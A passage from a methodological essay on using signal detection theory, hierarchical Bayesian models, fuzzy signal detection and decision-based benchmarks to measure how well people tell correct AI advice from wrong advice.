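| 0 of 2 | 25% | 2.09 | −0.08 | 1.90 |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 1.12 | −0.56 | 1.22 |
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 0.15 | −1.04 | 0.55 |

The corrections make it possible to calculate d', but the estimate is still imprecise because it depends on so few wrong answers. Ana may look like a very good judge of advice or a very poor one, depending on how she responds to just two of them. Under the log-linear rule, someone who accepted every correct answer and rejected both wrong ones would score only 2.90, however good their judgment was.

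Averaging over many participants reduces the noise but leaves a bias. A person who accepts all 20 answers has shown no discrimination, yet the log-linear rule gives them a d' of 0.97 and the 1/(2N) rule gives them 1.24. This is because the corrections move a rate based on two trials much further from 100% than a rate based on 18. Someone who accepted a random 95% of all advice would average about 0.67 under the log-linear rule, although their true d' is zero. A study with many such people could report moderate discrimination when they had none.

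In Hautus's simulations, the log-linear rule always underestimated d', but the example shows that this does not hold when correct answers far outnumber wrong ones. The simulations also showed that the 1/(2N) rule can underestimate d' for people who accept nearly everything. For an observer with a true d' of 1 and a false alarm rate of 95%, its average estimate from 100 trials was only 0.56.

One way to remove the bias in the example is to make the amount added to each count proportional to the number of trials with that kind of advice. This adds 0.9 to both the acceptances and the rejections of correct advice, and 0.1 to both counts for wrong advice. The person who accepts everything then gets a d' of zero, but Ana's possible scores spread even further, from −0.64 to 2.74. Researchers should publish the raw counts whichever rule they choose.

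### Borrowing information from other participants

Hierarchical Bayesian models are a better solution for groups. Peters and Scharlau used one in which each participant has their own d' and c, drawn from bell curves that describe the whole group. The model estimates the individual and group values together. When a participant has little data, their estimates are pulled towards the group average and have greater uncertainty.

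Suppose the other participants' wrong-acceptance rates centre on 50%, with about two thirds of people between 31% and 69%. Such a model then estimates Ana's rate at about 38% if she accepts neither wrong answer and about 62% if she accepts both. If her correct-acceptance rate is known to be 90%, her estimated d' ranges from 0.97 to 1.60, which is much closer to the true 1.28 than the corrected scores are.

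A model that pulls each person's estimate towards the group average can treat "none out of two" as ordinary data, so it does not strictly need a correction, although Peters and Scharlau applied the log-linear rule anyway. The estimates are good for comparing groups but less good for judging individuals. The estimate for a person who accepts all advice would also move towards the average, so an employer who used it to select reviewers might credit that person with an ability to tell good advice from bad that they lack.

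### Adding more errors

Researchers can measure d' with fewer pieces of advice if more of the advice is wrong. To measure Ana's d' with a standard error of 0.2, they would need about 860 pieces of advice from an AI that is right 95% of the time, 470 at 90% accuracy, 290 at 80% and 235 at 70%. Reducing the accuracy further, to 50%, would lower the number by only about ten.

However, people may behave differently when the AI makes more mistakes. Someone who encounters an error in every third case has good reason to check each answer, but may stop checking if only one in a hundred is wrong. *Leaving money on the table* found that people used an aid less efficiently as it became more reliable. An experiment with a 70%-accurate AI could therefore overestimate how well people would use advice from a 99%-accurate one.

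Overall acceptance rates also mislead when the AI's error rate changes during an experiment. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, the AI performed worse in the middle third, which contained about 29 of the 43 wrong answers it gave each person but only a quarter of the correct ones. The overall rate of accepting wrong answers therefore mostly reflects how people behaved when the AI was performing worse, while the rate for correct answers mostly reflects how they behaved when it was performing better.

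Pooling data across phases inflates d' if people become stricter while the AI is performing badly. Suppose a participant has a d' of 1 throughout but moves their threshold from −0.5 to 0 in the middle third, when the AI performs badly. Over the whole experiment, they accept 80% of the correct advice and 37% of the wrong advice, which gives a d' of 1.18. Calculating d' separately for each phase avoids this inflation, but leaves only about seven pieces of wrong advice in each of the good phases.

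A large study can keep errors rare by showing each participant only one. Anthropic did this when it showed each of 1,053 testers a single dangerous command. The wrong-acceptance rate for the group was precise, and the testers had not learned to expect bad commands. But researchers can at best calculate d' for the group in such a study, not for individuals.

### When the two spreads differ

The formula for d' assumes that the believability of correct advice varies as much as that of wrong advice. Berger and colleagues state this assumption. It may well be false, because some wrong answers are absurd and others are completely convincing. If wrong advice varies more, moving the threshold changes d' as well as c.

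In the following illustration, wrong advice has a mean believability of 0 (standard deviation 1.5), and correct advice has a mean of 1.5 (standard deviation 1). Only the threshold changes from row to row.

| Threshold | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Calculated d' | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 99% | 69% | 1.75 | −1.38 |
| 0 | 93% | 50% | 1.50 | −0.75 |
| +0.75 | 77% | 31% | 1.25 | −0.13 |
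| +1.5 | 50% | 16% | 1.00 | +0.50 |

If a warning moved people from the second row to the third, researchers would report that it had made them worse at recognising wrong advice, when it had only made them more cautious. If correct advice varied more than wrong advice, the same warning would instead appear to improve discrimination.

The problem is visible on an ROC curve, which plots the correct-acceptance rate against the wrong-acceptance rate. All four rows lie on a single curve with an area of about 0.80 under it. Plotting the z-values of the two rates gives a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for wrong advice divided by that for correct advice. The slope here is 1.5, whereas it would be 1 if the standard deviations were equal.

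One pair of hit and false-alarm rates gives only one point on the ROC curve, so researchers ask people to rate their confidence in the advice on a scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct". If the ratings from before and after a warning fall on the same curve, the warning has changed only the threshold; otherwise, discrimination has changed. Researchers can then report the area under the curve, which does not depend on where people set their threshold.

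Another advantage of ratings, and the reason Hautus recommends them, is that people who use the whole scale rarely produce rates of 0 or 1 at every step, and researchers can merge neighbouring steps that do. But a curve based on only two wrong answers is unreliable whatever the scale. To measure the area under the curve without any threshold, researchers can show people two pieces of advice, one correct and one wrong, and ask which is correct. In theory, the share of right choices equals that area, although few people receive advice in that form at work.

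### Alternating between following and ignoring

Signal detection theory also assumes that people weigh the evidence in every case, but someone who never does can have the same d' and c as someone who always does.

Suppose Dan accepts 40% of the advice without looking at the case. In the remaining cases, he ignores the advice and answers for himself, and he is right 83.3% of the time whether or not the AI is. On a two-choice task, his rates are

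correct-acceptance rate = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.833 = 90%

wrong-acceptance rate = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.167 = 50%

These rates match Ana's, so Dan also has a d' of 1.28 and a c of −0.64. But if Ana judges advice only by her own reading of each case, she would be right about 74% of the time without the AI. To improve, she needs better evidence or more skill. Dan already has the skill, with an unaided d' of 1.93, but he uses it in only some cases. If he used it in every case and set the best threshold for an AI that is right 80% of the time, his final accuracy would rise from 82% to 88%.

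Dan's d' also depends on how often he defers. It would be 1.93 if he never accepted advice blindly and 0.87 if he accepted it blindly 80% of the time. A change in how often he defers would therefore look like a change in his ability to recognise bad advice.

Bartlett and McCarley point out that the coin-flip rule and probability matching are versions of Dan's strategy that differ only in how often the person defers. Researchers interpreting a d' for advice should take seriously the possibility that people alternate between deferring and using their own judgment, given the results of *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and of Tikhomirov and colleagues.

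A few glaring errors would help distinguish Dan from Ana, because Ana would reject nearly all of them and Dan would still accept 40%. Bartlett and McCarley proposed easier images for the dot task for a similar purpose.

### Thresholds that move or differ

People may also change their thresholds as they learn about the AI, which can make their discrimination look worse than it is. Suppose a person has a constant d' of 2 but moves from a threshold of −1 in the first half of a study to +1 in the second. From the earlier table for the airport screener, the hit and false-alarm rates are 98% and 50% in the first half, and 50% and 2% in the second. The averages are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of 1.28 instead of 2.

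The same thing happens when researchers combine people with different thresholds before calculating d'. This probably explains part of the gap between two estimates from Peters and Scharlau's experiments. The total counts for all participants give a d' for the advice of about 1.2, while the individual estimates average 1.37. Many of the values calculated from published totals in the comparison of studies above are likely to be somewhat too low for the same reason.

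Researchers can calculate d' for each person and each part of the study if enough trials contain wrong advice. Otherwise, they can use a probit regression, which predicts the z-value of the acceptance rate from the correctness of the advice, the participant and the trial number. The effect of correctness is d', and the model can let both d' and c change gradually over time. However, if people's thresholds jump from one case to the next for no measurable reason, this lowers d', and no model can distinguish it from noisy evidence.

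### Not looking and not being able to tell

A reviewer can have a low d' because they cannot recognise wrong advice or because they do not examine the advice. Training might help with the first problem, while the second might require more time, fewer cases or a better reason to check.

Not checking an AI's answers can be a sensible choice. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and a reviewer spends 30 seconds checking each answer and recognises half of the errors. The reviewer catches one error in every 200 checks, or one per 100 minutes of work. If the errors are harmless, checking is a waste of time. If they are dangerous, checking may be well worth the effort, but the harm from a missed error often falls on someone other than the reviewer.

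Researchers can also measure effort with the glaring errors that expose Dan's strategy. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Professionals who read it could probably see the danger, but some may have approved it anyway because they were working in a test environment. Researchers can check this by recording whether people opened the source, where they looked and how long they took. They can also pay more for catching errors. If d' rises, lack of effort was at least part of the problem. If it stays the same, people may have reached the limit of their ability, or the payment may have been too small to matter.

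Participants who know that researchers are testing their judgement may also put more effort into checking advice than they usually would. A d' measured in the laboratory is therefore better evidence of people's ability to tell good advice from bad than of how well they do so in everyday use.

### Advice that is partly correct

All these calculations require advice to be either correct or wrong, but much of the advice language models give is only partly correct. A summary may contain four accurate statements and one false one, and the reader may accept only some of them.

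*Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) addresses a similar problem in judgements about the world. Its main example is air traffic control, using the rule that two aircraft are in conflict if they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller with many climbing and descending aircraft might treat a separation of 8 miles as fairly urgent, while another might be relaxed about 6 miles in level flight. The paper therefore lets an event be a signal to some degree, s, between 0 and 1, and a response be positive to some degree, r.

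Their method has four steps. The researcher first chooses functions that turn the facts and the response into s and r, and then divides each case among the four outcomes. The third step is to add up the shares to obtain the rates, and the fourth is to calculate sensitivity and the criterion from the rates. Applied to advice, with s as the degree to which it is correct and r as the degree to which the person accepts it, the usual rules for dividing a case are

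correct advice accepted = the smaller of s and r

correct advice rejected = s − r, or 0 if that is negative

wrong advice accepted = r − s, or 0 if that is negative

wrong advice rejected = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

The table applies them to four invented cases.

| s | r | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
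| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The correct-acceptance rate is 2.6 / 2.8 = 93% and the wrong-acceptance rate is 0.6 / 1.2 = 50%, so d' is 1.47 and c is −0.73. If the researcher had rounded s and r to 0 or 1, the person would have been scored as accepting everything and showing no discrimination. The fuzzy analysis records that they were less willing to accept the worst answer than the best.

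Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the functions for s and r can seem somewhat arbitrary in fuzzy logic. They consider this less of a problem for s, because researchers can usually base it on something physical, such as the distance between two aircraft. A summary or a legal argument has no such quantity, so somebody has to decide whether one false statement in five makes the advice 80% correct or worthless.

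A more serious difficulty arises when advice has separate parts, because the rules compare how much is correct with how much the person accepts, but not which parts. If four fifths of a summary is correct and the reader keeps four fifths of it, then by these rules the reader has made no mistake, even if they deleted an accurate statement and kept the false one. It is better to score each statement separately, as Braun and colleagues did with the details that an AI extracted from CVs. Fuzzy signal detection theory is better suited to a single judgement that can be more or less right, such as an estimate of how urgently a patient needs treatment.

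### A definition based on decisions

Most researchers call reliance appropriate if a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Guo and colleagues raise the more basic objection that this definition mixes up estimating how likely the AI is to be right with deciding what to do given that estimate. A person may misjudge the probability, or judge it well but apply the wrong rule, perhaps because they value the outcomes differently from the researcher. The definition also treats all mistakes alike, although accepting wrong advice is a minor failing if the AI and the person were about equally likely to be right, and a serious one if the person was much more likely to be right.

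Guo and colleagues instead define over-reliance as choosing the AI's answer in disagreements more often than an ideal decision maker with the same information would, and under-reliance as choosing it less often. They use payoffs to measure reliance loss and discrimination loss, both introduced earlier.

In an invented example, the AI is right in 60 of 100 disagreements and the person is right in the other 40. The available evidence would support a d' of 1.5 for the advice.

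| Decision maker | Chooses the AI's answer | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 60 |
| Ideal | 63% | 78 |
| Ideal, but limited to the person's reliance level | 50% | 76 |
| The person (accepts 35 correct and 15 wrong answers) | 50% | 60 |

The person relies on the AI too little, but correcting that would recover only about 2 of the 18 decisions they lose. The other 16 or so are discrimination loss, because the person accepts the AI's answer in the wrong cases.

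Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. People did accept too much advice, but this accounted for little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging which advice to accept, so better explanations would have to show when the AI was likely to fail. In another reanalysis, of the hotel-review study, even the ideal decision maker gained hardly anything from people's own answers, so that experiment could provide little evidence about whether people and AI can do better together.

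Like signal detection theory, Guo and colleagues' approach separates discrimination from the overall readiness to accept advice, and it requires known outcomes. It adds a benchmark based on the information people had, without assuming normal distributions. It also measures mistakes by their consequences, which d' does not.

But the benchmark is difficult to estimate when every case is a different text, because the data contain only one outcome per case and a model fitted to them can match every outcome perfectly. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting benchmark as an upper limit and obtain a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They report that their conclusions hold with both.

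Discrimination loss also depends on how much advice people accept. In the example above, a person who chose the AI's answer in a random half of the disagreements would have a d' of zero and lose about 26 decisions through poor discrimination. If they chose it in a random 90%, their d' would still be zero, but they would lose only about 10 decisions, because even an ideal decision maker who had to accept that much advice could reject the AI's answer in only 10% of the disagreements.

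In the hotel-review study, people who learned the AI's accuracy had less discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of important words. Guo and colleagues conclude that knowing the accuracy helped them recognise when the AI was better. Yet overall accuracy gives no reason to trust one answer more than another. These people also accepted more of the AI's advice than any other group, which could have reduced their discrimination loss without making them any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Reporting how often each group accepted right and wrong advice, alongside the losses, would help to distinguish between these explanations.
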